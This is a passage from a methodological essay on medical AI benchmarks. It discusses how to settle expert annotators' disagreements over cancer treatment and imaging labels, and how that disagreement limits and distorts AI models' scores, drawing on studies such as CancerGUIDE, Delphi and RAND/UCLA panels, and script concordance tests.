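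This is weaker support for selective voting than it seems. Ratings of B, C and D always counted as wrong in this test, so a model that answered A for every patient would have scored 0.5. The three consultants the paper calls highly learnable include the two whose models correctly identified the most patients who left alive. The selective vote may have done better because these consultants gave A more readily, not because they were more consistent. In a second test, with five hours of data per patient, the selective vote was only slightly ahead when moderate ratings could also count as correct.

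Consistent annotators can also disagree. Two of the highly learnable consultants rated the same patients, but one gave the middle rating, C, to 3% of them and the other gave it to 37%. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be clinically valid. Leaving out erratic annotators can reduce noise, but it does not show which of two consistent annotators is right. A builder who has repeat readings can measure consistency without training a model.

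### Voting on whole decision trees

Annotators can also vote on general rules instead of individual patients. Putora, Panje and colleagues (2014), in *Objective consensus from decision trees*, proposed a method with three steps:

1. Each hospital describes how it chooses treatment, and coordinators convert the description into a decision tree for the hospital to correct.
2. The coordinators make sure that all the trees define patient features in the same way.
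3. For every combination of features, software finds the commonest recommendation and the share of hospitals that gave it. A tie counts as no consensus.

They tried this with 16 radiation oncology centres that treat prostate cancer. Each recommendation consisted of a radiation dose and the length of any hormone-blocking treatment. The trees used three features: the tumour's extent, the blood level of a protein called PSA, and the Gleason score, which describes how abnormal the cancer cells look. Each feature had three levels, giving 27 combinations. In the part of the combined tree shown in the paper, one recommendation was the most common for a Gleason score of 7, but no single recommendation was most common for the other scores.

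*Applied Swarm-based medicine* (Panje, Glatzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a later survey of 24 Swiss centres that found even less agreement. No combination of dose and treatment length was chosen by a majority of centres, and in several situations no single combination was the most common. This is partly because the answers were so detailed that two centres giving the same dose counted as disagreeing if they differed on the length of hormone treatment.

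Once the trees exist, the benchmark's builder can look up a label for any patient the trees cover without paying for another reading. The hospitals can also answer anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in a meeting.

Standardizing the decision trees removes clinical detail. In a project on brain tumours, Panje and colleagues found that six centres defined poor performance status in six different ways. The coordinators merged these definitions and advanced age into two categories, "fit" and "unfit". They also left out features mentioned by fewer than a set number of centres, such as three. They dropped pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that rules out a particular drug, so a benchmark patient with this condition could receive a dangerous label. Putora and colleagues recommend using fewer than ten features, which is far too few for a tree like CancerGUIDE's, which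 has 3,302 nodes.

The method does not correct mistakes either. Coordinators must not comment on the recommendations, to avoid influencing the hospitals. Panje and colleagues saw several recommendations that contradicted well-established evidence, and they warn that a majority opinion is not necessarily correct.

### A third reader

Instead of counting votes, the builder can send disputed cases to a third reader, usually a more senior specialist, whose decision becomes the label. Studying the whole record takes this reader as much work as casting a third vote would, but the reader normally sees the first two answers and can reject both.

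Moll and colleagues used this method for their questions about myeloma patients. When two oncologists disagreed, a senior haematologist saw their answers side by side, with their comments and any documents they had cited. The haematologist could accept one answer or write another. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist checked that answer against the record. They excluded 31 of the 500 questions, 29 of them because neither oncologist had answered.

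Some labels were still wrong after this process. The same haematologist later reviewed 115 answers in which an AI system differed from the labels, and found that the label was wrong in 11 and that both answers were defensible in another 39. In those 39, the single label had left out an acceptable answer. Nobody rechecked the questions on which the AI system matched the label, so more labels may be wrong.

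The haematologist had also drafted the questions, and no second expert reviewed the decisions on disputed answers. One person's view of myeloma care therefore shaped the questions, the disputed labels and the classification of the AI system's errors.

### Discussion until agreement

Discussion lets annotators point out evidence that others have missed. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared discussion with voting, using 1,958 photographs of the eye. Three retina specialists graded each photograph independently for diabetic retinopathy, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

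Each specialist alone found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. A majority vote of their first grades found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% reached that grade only after discussion. The same three people supplied both the votes and the consensus, so this does not prove that the vote was wrong in those cases.

The reasons for the changes are better evidence that discussion corrects mistakes, including those a vote cannot correct because most of the voters made them. A retina specialist examined 193 photographs on which the consensus differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. In 36% of them, the most common cause, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts that looked like disease, such as dust on the lens.

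Discussion also revealed that some of the retina specialists had been looking for signs of swelling in a wider area of the eye than the protocol specified. The group agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, and its members later said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. The final labels therefore partly reflect rules that the specialists developed during the study.

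Cancer treatment is harder to settle this way. On 4 October 2024, 52 Danish lung cancer specialists met to reconsider 15 of the fictitious cases that had divided four hospital boards in the earlier study. They sat in five regional groups with their usual colleagues. A radiologist and a nuclear medicine specialist presented the scans to everyone, each group submitted its answers electronically, and then all the groups discussed the differences together. Gouliaev and colleagues compared the results with those of the earlier, separate meetings.

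| All groups agreed on | Separate meetings | 2024 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 3 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Whether to aim for a cure | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Treatment | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| All of these | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The article's text and tables differ slightly on some counts. For example, the text lists one case of earlier agreement on treatment, while the tables list none.

More than discussion changed between the two rounds. The boards had looked at the scans separately in the first round, but one presentation guided all the groups in the second. Regulators had approved new treatments in the meantime, and the day began with lectures on them. The organisers had also chosen the cases with the most serious disagreements. Some of these were probably due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen even if nothing else had changed. The published counts do not separate the groups'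 first answers from any changes made during the general discussion.

Three cases lacked a performance status and two had untested fluid around the lung, so discussion could not resolve them. Other disputes were about treatment, such as whether to give chemotherapy with radiation or to give immunotherapy and chemotherapy followed by surgery.

The meeting was also expensive. Its three 90-minute sessions took a total of 234 hours of specialists' time. At CancerGUIDE's rate of $500 an hour, that is about $7,800 per case. A half-hour conversation between two annotators would cost $500 and might settle the simpler conflicts just as well, but the final label would not show whether one of them had found a mistake or deferred to the other.

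### When another adjudicator would decide otherwise

Adjudication, by a third reader or by discussion, has a clear advantage when someone has overlooked evidence. The main objection is that a different adjudicator might have decided differently. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this with chatbot answers to medical questions. Annotators looked for factual errors, and an AI model flagged additional possible errors. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then separately judged 834 passages, nearly all of which had divided the annotators or been flagged only by the AI model.

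Two medical experts judged the same 114 passages and disagreed on 22 (19%). Two fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%). These passages were more contentious than ordinary text, so the rates are weak evidence of how often experts would disagree in general. They are better evidence of what happens once a dispute reaches an adjudicator. Cecil and Freedman could not tell how many disagreements were slips rather than real differences of judgement. The adjudicators also read comments from the annotators and the AI model, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have led both adjudicators in a pair to the same wrong answer.

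If the medical experts' rate applied to CancerGUIDE, and 44 of its 121 cases needed adjudication, a different adjudicator would change eight or nine labels. The number could be higher, because choosing a treatment takes more judgement than checking a fact. Even so, adjudication would be better than picking one of the two answers at random. The builder can limit the problem by having a second adjudicator decide a sample of the disputed cases without seeing the first one's decisions. If the two adjudicators often disagree, the builder should not treat the adjudicated labels as settled.

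Adjudicating only the conflicts also misses mistakes that the annotators share. When Cecil and Freedman applied their method to another benchmark, MedExpert, medical experts found errors in 78% of the passages that the AI model had flagged but the original annotators had not. Their definition of an error was broader than MedExpert's, so some of these were not mistakes under the original rules. A benchmark builder should still send the adjudicator some cases on which the annotators agreed.

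### Formal panels

Formal panels collect experts' opinions while limiting the influence of the loudest or most senior person. In the Delphi method, experts anonymously rate their agreement with a list of statements. They then see a summary of everyone's ratings and can revise their own. The organisers repeat this until agreement is high enough. Panje and colleagues point out that seeing the group's view can push people with unusual opinions towards it.

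The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method adds a meeting but does not require consensus. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the steps:

1. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of detailed patient scenarios.
2. Each expert works alone and rates the treatment for every scenario from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the opposite.
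3. The experts meet for one or two days with a moderator. They see how the group's ratings were distributed, discuss the disagreements and may rewrite unclear scenarios.
4. Each expert rates every scenario again, alone.

A treatment counts as "appropriate" if the experts' median rating is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6, and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. If the experts still disagree widely, the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from disagreement caused by tiredness or misunderstanding.

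At $500 an hour, one eight-hour meeting of nine experts would cost $36,000, not counting the evidence review and the ratings done at home. A meeting makes more sense for a long list of scenarios than for a few disputed records. The method also may not produce a single answer, because a panel can rate several treatments as appropriate for the same patient, so it is better suited to building a set of acceptable treatments.

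Another panel may also reach different conclusions. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) had three nine-member panels rate the same scenarios for each of two procedures. Pairs of panels agreed on whether treatment was inappropriate 94% to 96% of the time for procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, and 70% to 88% of the time for hysterectomy. Kappa was only about 0.5 for both. When the researchers applied the panels' criteria to real patients, the share of procedures classified as inappropriate varied by 100% from panel to panel. They concluded that such criteria should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

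A panel's rating can hide wide variation among doctors. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* compared a panel's ratings of 68 heart scenarios with those of a separate group of physicians. The group's overall ratings matched the panel's in 84% of scenarios, but individual physicians' agreement with the panel ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.05, barely better than chance, to 0.76.

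Some AI benchmarks use the rating scale without holding the meeting. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians independently rate each of 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. The three ratings were within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This measure is lenient because it counts ratings of 6 and 8 as agreement, although 6 means "uncertain" and 8 means "appropriate".

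The benchmark keeps "uncertain" as a category. Recommending an action with this rating does not count as a harmful error, although it can still lower an AI system's overall score. The benchmark classifies an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise lowers the severity by one level. This prevents one cautious physician from making an error look severe, but it also lets one physician who does not recognise a serious danger override two who do.

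Whichever kind of panel a builder uses, readers need to know how it worked. *The LEADING guideline* sets reporting standards for expert panels that establish diagnoses. Its literature search excluded panels that decided on treatment, so it only partly fits a treatment benchmark.

### Matching the method to the conflict

The best method depends on why the annotators disagreed.

| Method | Slip | Missing information | Real difference of judgement |
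|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Corrects it unless most annotators made the same slip | Adopts the commonest guess | Adopts the commonest view |
| Third reader | Usually corrects it | Can identify the gap or exclude the case | Adopts one expert's view |
| Discussion | Usually corrects it | Can identify the gap | May reach agreement or hide dissent |
| RAND/UCLA panel | Can correct it in the second round | Can rewrite the scenario | Can record the treatment as uncertain |

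A builder can save money by starting with a short discussion in which both annotators point to the evidence for their answers. In CancerGUIDE, this was enough to correct the staging error and settle the dispute over the patient's history. If the case is missing a fact, the builder should add it and have different annotators label the case again, because the original annotators are no longer independent after discussing it.

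The remaining conflicts are mostly matters of judgement. If one oncologist still prefers nivolumab for the invented patient and the other pembrolizumab, a third oncologist can break the tie without making the losing answer wrong. It is better to keep the case and record both answers, because excluding it would make the benchmark easier by removing the kind of decision on which specialists differ.

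## How label disagreement changes an AI system's score

In CancerGUIDE, the best models matched the labels in 36.4% of cases, but two clinicians who read the same case agreed only 63.6% of the time. Most labels came from a single clinician, so a fair interpretation of the models' score has to account for how often clinicians differ.

### The claim that agreement is a ceiling

A common rule of thumb is that the level of agreement between people is the highest score a computer can reach. Unell and colleagues applied it when they described their clinicians' agreement on seven of nine cases as a realistic upper bound for AI systems. The protocol *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews* also calls for judging AI systems against "reliability ceilings" set by pairs of human raters.

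In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the origin of the rule that a system cannot score higher than the agreement between its annotators. They quoted six papers on language processing that stated the rule, some by leading researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that established it. They found 20 systems that broke it, with a median score of 0.84 and a median agreement between annotators of 0.75. In one task, detecting deception in material from real trials, people did only slightly better than chance, and the system's score was much higher than their agreement.

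Boguslav and Cohen searched for counterexamples, so the 20 systems do not show how often the rule fails. Across all the systems they collected, the median score was 0.64, well below the median agreement. Some of the counterexamples may come from comparing different measures, because researchers often report kappa for annotators and a score not corrected for chance for the system. Still, no system could exceed a strict ceiling, and simple arithmetic shows why some systems should score above annotator agreement.

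### If each case has one correct path

Suppose every case has exactly one correct path, and each annotator finds it with probability q, independently of the other. Suppose also that two annotators who go wrong never choose the same wrong path. They then agree only when both are right:

agreement = q × q = q²

CancerGUIDE's agreement of 0.636 implies that q is √0.636, or about 0.80. In 100 cases, each annotator would be right about 80 times, and both would be right about 64 times. A perfect system would match a single annotator's labels in the 80 or so cases the annotator got right. Its score would be higher than the agreement between annotators because only one person's mistakes would lower it, instead of two people's.

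The same assumptions can be used to correct an imperfect system's score. Suppose the system finds the correct path with probability a, the annotator does so with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. The system matches the label only when both are right, so its expected score is a × q, and dividing the observed score by q estimates a. For the best CancerGUIDE models, this gives 0.364 / 0.80, or about 0.46. That would mean they found the correct path in about 46% of cases, and that about a fifth of their correct answers were marked wrong because the labels were faulty.

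The estimate of the clinicians' agreement comes from only 11 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.85. The correction changes a good deal across that range.

| Agreement between annotators | Annotator's accuracy, and a perfect system's score | Best models' score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.636 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

The corrected score falls as agreement rises, because with better labels, less of the shortfall can be attributed to the annotators. The table also gives no margin of error for 0.364, although it comes from only 121 cases. Allowing for both sources of sampling error gives a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.63. The correction divides every model's score by the same number, so it cannot change their order and matters only for judging how good a system is in absolute terms.

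Under these assumptions, even seven in nine would not be a ceiling. A perfect system would score about 0.88, the square root of seven in nine, which is about ten percentage points higher.

An AI system's score depends on which annotator wrote the labels. Suppose two oncologists answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients. They agree on 70 and are right about all of them. On each of the other 30, exactly one of them is right. If that is always the first oncologist, a perfect system scores 100% against the first oncologist's labels and 70% against the second's. If each oncologist is right about some of the 30, the system's score against either one's labels falls between 70% and 100%.

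### If several paths are correct

The correction fails when a patient has more than one correct path. Suppose that for patients like the invented woman with lung cancer, 76% of oncologists choose nivolumab and 24% choose pembrolizumab, and both drugs are acceptable. Two oncologists picked at random would agree in 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%, of cases, the same rate as before, even though no oncologist has made a mistake.

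| AI system | Expected score against one oncologist's labels | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always recommends nivolumab | 0.76 | 100% |
| Chooses each drug as often as the oncologists do | 0.64 | 100% |
| Always recommends pembrolizumab | 0.24 | 100% |

If an evaluator divided the third system's score by 0.80, the result would be 0.30, although every answer it gave was acceptable.

On this reading, a system that answers like another clinician has an expected score of 0.636. That score is a useful comparison but not a ceiling, because a system that always gives the most popular answer scores higher.

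The square root of the agreement, about 0.80, is a ceiling on a system's expected score under both readings. In any one case, a system's chance of matching a randomly chosen annotator is at most the share of annotators who favour the most common answer. That share can't exceed the square root of the agreement on the case, and averaging over many cases doesn't raise the limit. The argument depends on annotators working independently and on the system having no information about who wrote each label. A system trained on one annotator's past answers could exceed the limit by learning that person's habits, and a system could also exceed it by chance on a small benchmark.

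Agreement figures count mismatches without recording the reasons for them, so they cannot show which reading is right. The two conflicts that CancerGUIDE's clinicians settled somewhat support the idea of one correct path, but the two disputes about compliance could fit either reading.

More readings per case would help show whether a case has more than one acceptable path. If ten oncologists read a case that has one correct path, about eight should choose it and the other two should make different mistakes. If the case has two acceptable paths, those in the minority should choose the same alternative. Several oncologists can also make the same mistake, so the builder should show each oncologist the rival answer, without saying who gave it, and ask whether it is acceptable. When oncologists accept an answer they did not choose, the disagreement is a matter of preference.

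Another test is to compare the answers of separate panels. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays alone, then discussed their disagreements online in two panels of three. Most disagreements ended within two rounds. Taking each panel's majority vote improved agreement for all six findings, and discussion improved it further for some. The original disagreement was probably error if two panels that never met settle on the same answer, but there may be more than one defensible choice if each settles firmly on a different one. Disagreements about treatment may well be settled less often than those about X-rays, since the Danish lung specialists who met to discuss 15 disputed cases agreed on treatment in only five.

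### A simulated model that outscores its annotators

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the rule with two simulated annotators. Each case was a single number to be labelled "yes" or "no". The larger the number, the more likely each annotator was to say "yes", but neither was fully consistent. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 cases, half labelled by each annotator, and tested it on 100 new cases that both had labelled. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

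The results were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall for yes-or-no questions. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that match a "yes" label, and recall is the share of "yes" labels that the system finds. The annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average against the annotators was 0.67. The model's kappa was also higher, at about 0.35 compared with 0.16 for the annotators.

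The model did better because it always gave the likelier answer. If two annotators each independently say "yes" to a certain kind of case 70% of the time, they agree with each other on 58% of those cases (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always says "yes" agrees with either of them on 70%.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", hid some relevant information from the model and made the model's answers erratic. They tried 54 combinations, and the model came out ahead in 46. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It fell behind in the other eight combinations, and in all of them the annotators were using information that the model lacked. An oncology system that reads only notes could fall behind for the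 same reason if the annotators had also seen the scans.

The simulation shows that a system's score can exceed the agreement between annotators, but not that this usually happens with medical AI systems. The model learned directly from the two people who wrote the test labels, and it had only two answers to choose from. A general-purpose chatbot choosing among 48 treatments has neither advantage.

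### Mistakes that the system shares with the annotators

The correction also assumes that the AI system and the annotator make errors independently. If both make the same mistake, the system earns a point for a wrong answer.

Two hypothetical systems are each right in 50 of 100 cases and are scored against labels that are right in 80. One system's mistakes are independent of the annotator's. The other repeats the annotator's mistake in all 20 cases where the label is wrong.

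| | Independent mistakes | Repeats the annotator's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with correct labels | 40 | 50 |
| Matches with wrong labels | 0 | 20 |
| Score | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Score after dividing by 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the second system, the raw score is already too high, and the correction makes it worse.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) showed in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that a raw score never overstates true accuracy, apart from sampling error, if the system meets one condition. When the label is wrong, the system must be at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. The second system in the table fails this condition completely.

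They checked the condition on tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers and several computer models picked out the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. When the workers' combined answer was wrong, the models were right between 58% and 100% of the time, so the condition held. But a program that counts coloured shapes is unlikely to make the same mistakes as people. A language model that learned medicine from texts written by doctors may share more of their mistakes. If the models also relied on CancerGUIDE's unchecked guideline tree, an error in the tree could have led them to the same wrong node as the clinicians.

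Annotators can also share mistakes with each other. Suppose two annotators are each right in 70 of 100 cases. If both are right in 55 cases and give the same wrong answer in nine, they agree in 64, and the square-root formula gives an accuracy of 80% instead of 70%. Xu and colleagues proved that the square root of the average agreement is an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy, as long as one annotator being right does not make another less likely to be right. CancerGUIDE's annotators were therefore right in at most about 80% of cases, apart from sampling error.

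The correction can raise a score too much if everyone finds the same cases hard, even if they don't make identical mistakes. Suppose annotators are always right in the easy half of a benchmark and right 52% of the time in the hard half. Their agreement is again about 64%. If a system is right in 73% of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, its score and its true accuracy would both be about 0.364. Dividing the score by 0.80 would raise it as if the system had answered some hard cases correctly, when it had answered none correctly.

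Xu and colleagues combined their two results into a test for systems that outperform people. If a system's score against the combined labels is higher than the square root of the annotators' agreement, the system is more accurate than the average annotator, provided both conditions hold. In a task where five people judged how two sentences were related, this threshold was 0.879 and the best model scored 0.919. CancerGUIDE's best score was 0.364, far below its threshold of 0.80. This method therefore can't show that the models are better than the clinicians, though the low score doesn't prove they are worse.

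Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers to check the conditions. For cancer treatment, a builder could sample cases where the system's answer matches the label and ask experts to work through them without seeing that answer. If the experts often reach a different answer, the score is too high.

### Disputed cases hide weak systems

Disagreement can also make a weak system look as good as a specialist. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this by comparing an expert's answer to the toss of a biased coin. Several experts label each case, and the majority answer becomes the label. If the share of experts who gave that answer is p, the model assumes that another expert would also give it with probability p. Over many such cases:

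expected accuracy = p

If three of five experts chose the label in every case, another expert would score about 60%, and the chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 such cases would be about one in 60,000. If nine in ten experts chose the label, that chance would be 99%. On yes-or-no questions, a system that guesses at random scores about 50% on both sets of cases, so it trails the expert by about 10 points on the first set and 40 on the second.

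For F1, the result also depends on m, the share of cases with a "yes" label:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

| Share of cases labelled "yes" | Expected F1 when p = 0.6 | Expected F1 when p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.15 |

F1 falls for rare findings because even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Among 1,000 patients of whom ten have a disease, an expert who matches the label 90% of the time finds nine of the ten but also flags 99 healthy people. The formula assumes that experts err equally often on sick and healthy patients, which may be too pessimistic, since many healthy patients are easy to recognise. Even so, a low F1 for a rare finding does not prove poor skill.

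Elangovan and colleagues tested the coin-toss model on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings. Three other radiologists and four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini, answered the same questions. When all five labels matched, the three radiologists' average accuracy was 95%. When the labels split three to two, their average was 63%, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts.

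The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show how the gap between the radiologists and an AI model changes.

| Radiologists who chose the label | X-rays | Gemini 3 accuracy | Three radiologists' average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% | 5 points |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% | 13 points |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% | 26 points |
| All X-rays | 500 | 72% | 93% | 21 points |

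Gemini 3 missed devices that every radiologist could identify and invented others. These errors were barely apparent on the disputed X-rays, where its F1 score was slightly higher than the radiologists' (0.75 against 0.72).

For enlarged hearts, the overall F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.66 for Gemini 3 and 0.68 for the radiologists. On the unanimous X-rays, they were 0.35 and 0.70. Only about six of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few answers could have produced much of the difference. The accuracy gap was seven points on the unanimous X-rays and six overall. The results for support devices are stronger evidence of a weakness hidden by the overall score, because about 158 of the 345 unanimous X-rays showed a device.

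Disputed cases can also mislead someone choosing between two AI systems. Gemini 3 was clearly better than Gemini 2.5 on the X-rays where the radiologists were unanimous, but Gemini 2.5 seemed better on those where they split three to two.

Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 200,000 mammogram readings. The AI system trailed the doctors by 25 points where they disagreed and by 42 where they agreed. This evidence is weaker because no independent doctor read the images. The researchers simulated one by picking at random from the same opinions that had produced the label, so the simulated doctor was bound to score 100% whenever those opinions were unanimous.

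The coin-toss model predicts another expert's score, but it is less reliable as a limit on an AI system's score. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that chance could explain why Richie and colleagues' simulated model did better than its annotators. Chance could reasonably explain the result of one test of 100 cases, but the model's advantage held on average over 100 repetitions. A system that consistently gives the more popular answer has a real advantage. If 60% of all radiologists would report a finding, a panel of five has a majority for it 68% of the time, so a system that always reported it would score 68% instead of 60%.

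When two radiologists disagree about whether a device is present, any yes-or-no answer matches one of them. Treatment choice can have many more possible answers. If two oncologists choose different treatments from a list of 48, a random answer matches a given oncologist only about 2% of the time. Disputed treatment cases can therefore still reveal that a system is guessing, although they may not distinguish a good system from a mediocre one that knows the two popular options.

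### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping cases by how strongly the annotators agreed and reporting a separate score for each group. The report should also give the number of annotators per case, the number of cases in each group and, for yes-or-no questions, the share labelled "yes". They consider this essential when even experts score low. For yes-or-no tasks, they advise against judging a system by its overall score alone when that score is below 80%.

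This requires several independent answers for each case, because with only one, the builder cannot know how many other experts would have given it. An adjudicator's decision doesn't show this either, because it is one more opinion, according to Elangovan and colleagues.

Five readings of all 121 CancerGUIDE cases would cost about $234,000 at that benchmark's rates. Two readings of each would cost about $94,000, and at the observed rate of agreement, the readers would agree on about 77 cases and disagree on about 44. A system's score on the agreed cases would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a strong system from a weak one but not to rank close competitors. With only two readers, the agreed cases would also include some where both made the same mistake and some where a third oncologist would have disagreed.

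The disputed cases still matter, because doctors are more likely to want advice about patients whose care specialists disagree on. For those patients, a match with one annotator's label is only weak evidence that the system's answer is right, but an answer that no annotator chose, such as a targeted drug for a mutation the patient does not have, is worth examining more closely.

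## Scoring answers against the full range of expert opinion

A single label chosen by vote discards the experts' other answers. A soft label keeps them by recording the share of experts who chose each answer. An AI system's score then depends on how many experts it agrees with.

One of the ten patients in the Dutch tumour board study was a 49-year-old woman with a cancer near the centre of her left lung. Seven of the eleven boards recommended induction therapy (treatment to shrink the tumour before surgery). The other four recommended chemoradiotherapy (here, chemotherapy and radiation without surgery). The soft label for her case is therefore 7/11 (0.64) for induction therapy and 4/11 (0.36) for chemoradiotherapy.

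### Four scores for the same answer

| AI system's answer | Majority label | Expected match | Acceptable set | Script-concordance credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction therapy | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Chemoradiotherapy | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Surgery first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority label gives the treatment chosen by four boards the same score as an answer no board gave. Expected match is the chance of agreeing with a board picked at random, so even the best answer scores 0.64. The acceptable set in this example contains both treatments the boards chose, so they get equal credit. Script-concordance credit, a rule from medical exams, divides the votes for an answer by the votes for the most popular answer.

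For any one patient, expected match and script-concordance credit rank the answers in the same order, but expected match gives less weight in the total score to patients the boards disagree about. Suppose 11 boards split four, four and three over a patient. The two most popular answers each have an expected match of 0.36, so a system that gives an answer no board chose loses 0.36 of a point. Under script-concordance scoring it loses a full point, just as it would if the boards had been unanimous.

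The majority label is also the least stable of these scores. If 7 in 11 boards overall favoured induction therapy, a new panel of 11 boards would have a majority for chemoradiotherapy about one time in six. The two treatments would then swap their scores of 1 and 0, while their expected matches would change only by the shift in vote share.

All these scores depend on how the builder groups the answers. Hoeijmakers and colleagues report that six of the seven boards that chose induction therapy wanted chemotherapy with radiation, and one wanted chemotherapy alone. If the builder counted these as different treatments, the expected match for chemotherapy followed by surgery would fall from 0.64 to 0.09. The script-concordance credit for chemoradiotherapy without surgery would rise from 4/7 to 4/6, even though the boards' recommendations were the same. Ten of the 11 boards wanted both chemotherapy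 and radiation, so the boards disagreed mainly about whether to plan an operation as well.

### The script concordance test

Medical schools use the script concordance test to assess how trainees interpret new information in uncertain cases. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives the example of an elderly patient who may have a blood clot in the lung. A doctor is considering a CT scan, then learns that the patient has had slightly impaired kidney function, which the dye used in the scan could worsen. The examinee rates the effect of this fact on a scale from −2 (the scan is now strongly contraindicated) to +2 (strongly indicated), with 0 for no effect.

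Each member of a panel of experienced doctors takes the same test alone, and the panel's answers determine how much credit an examinee's answer earns. For example, if 15 of 18 panel members choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, an examinee earns 15/15, or 1 point, for −2, 2/15 (0.13) for −1 and 1/15 (0.07) for 0. Dividing by the number of votes for the most popular answer gives every question the same maximum score.

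In an ordinary multiple-choice exam, a question that divides the experts counts as a bad one. Removing such questions also removes much of the uncertainty that doctors face in practice. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel disagrees somewhat separate experienced from inexperienced examinees better than questions on which it agrees. Very wide disagreement mostly adds noise. They recommend a panel of 10 to 20, with at least 15 for high-stakes exams, because smaller panels give less reliable scores.

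The scoring rule can also be used without the exam. *NAPS* (2025), a study of AI for classifying sleep stages, uses the same division to compare each of five sleep technologists with the other four. The technologist with the highest score for a recording then breaks ties in the majority vote. The lung cancer example also uses only the rule, because the boards chose a treatment rather than rating the effect of a new fact.

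### High scores without clinical judgement

An examinee may be able to exploit the rule by always choosing the middle of the scale. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues calculated the scores this strategy would produce on three existing tests (*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, 2018).

| Test | Always answering 0 | Random answers | Average examinee |
|---|---|---|---|
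| Radiation oncology | 52.2% | 35.8% | 59.3% |
| Neurology | 53.2% | 35.9% | 67.9% |
| General surgery | 51.7% | 42.6% | 68.1% |

On the radiation oncology test, answering 0 to every question would score slightly higher than the average medical student (51.6%). Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees had done this. They could make the strategy fail on that test by removing most of the questions to which the panel's most common answer was 0. But those questions test whether an examinee can recognise irrelevant information, which is an important clinical skill.

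A treatment benchmark can have the same weakness. A program that recommended surgery first for all ten Dutch patients, without reading any records, would earn an average script-concordance credit of 0.83. It would match a randomly chosen board 61.8% of the time, while two boards matched each other 57.3% of the time. The program would do well because the researchers selected patients who had undergone surgery. For the 49-year-old woman, it would score zero. Benchmark builders can expose this problem by reporting the highest score a program could get by giving the same answer for every patient, next to the AI system's score.

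The choice of panel also affects scores. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored 985 students' answers to 30 questions against three panels of 20. The same answers received a median score of 69.1 against a panel of trainee doctors, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones.

### Script concordance tests for language models

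In 2025, McCoy and colleagues used the test to compare ten AI models with doctors and students. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the 750 questions came from ten datasets and had been answered by 1,070 students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior doctors. OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and senior doctors.

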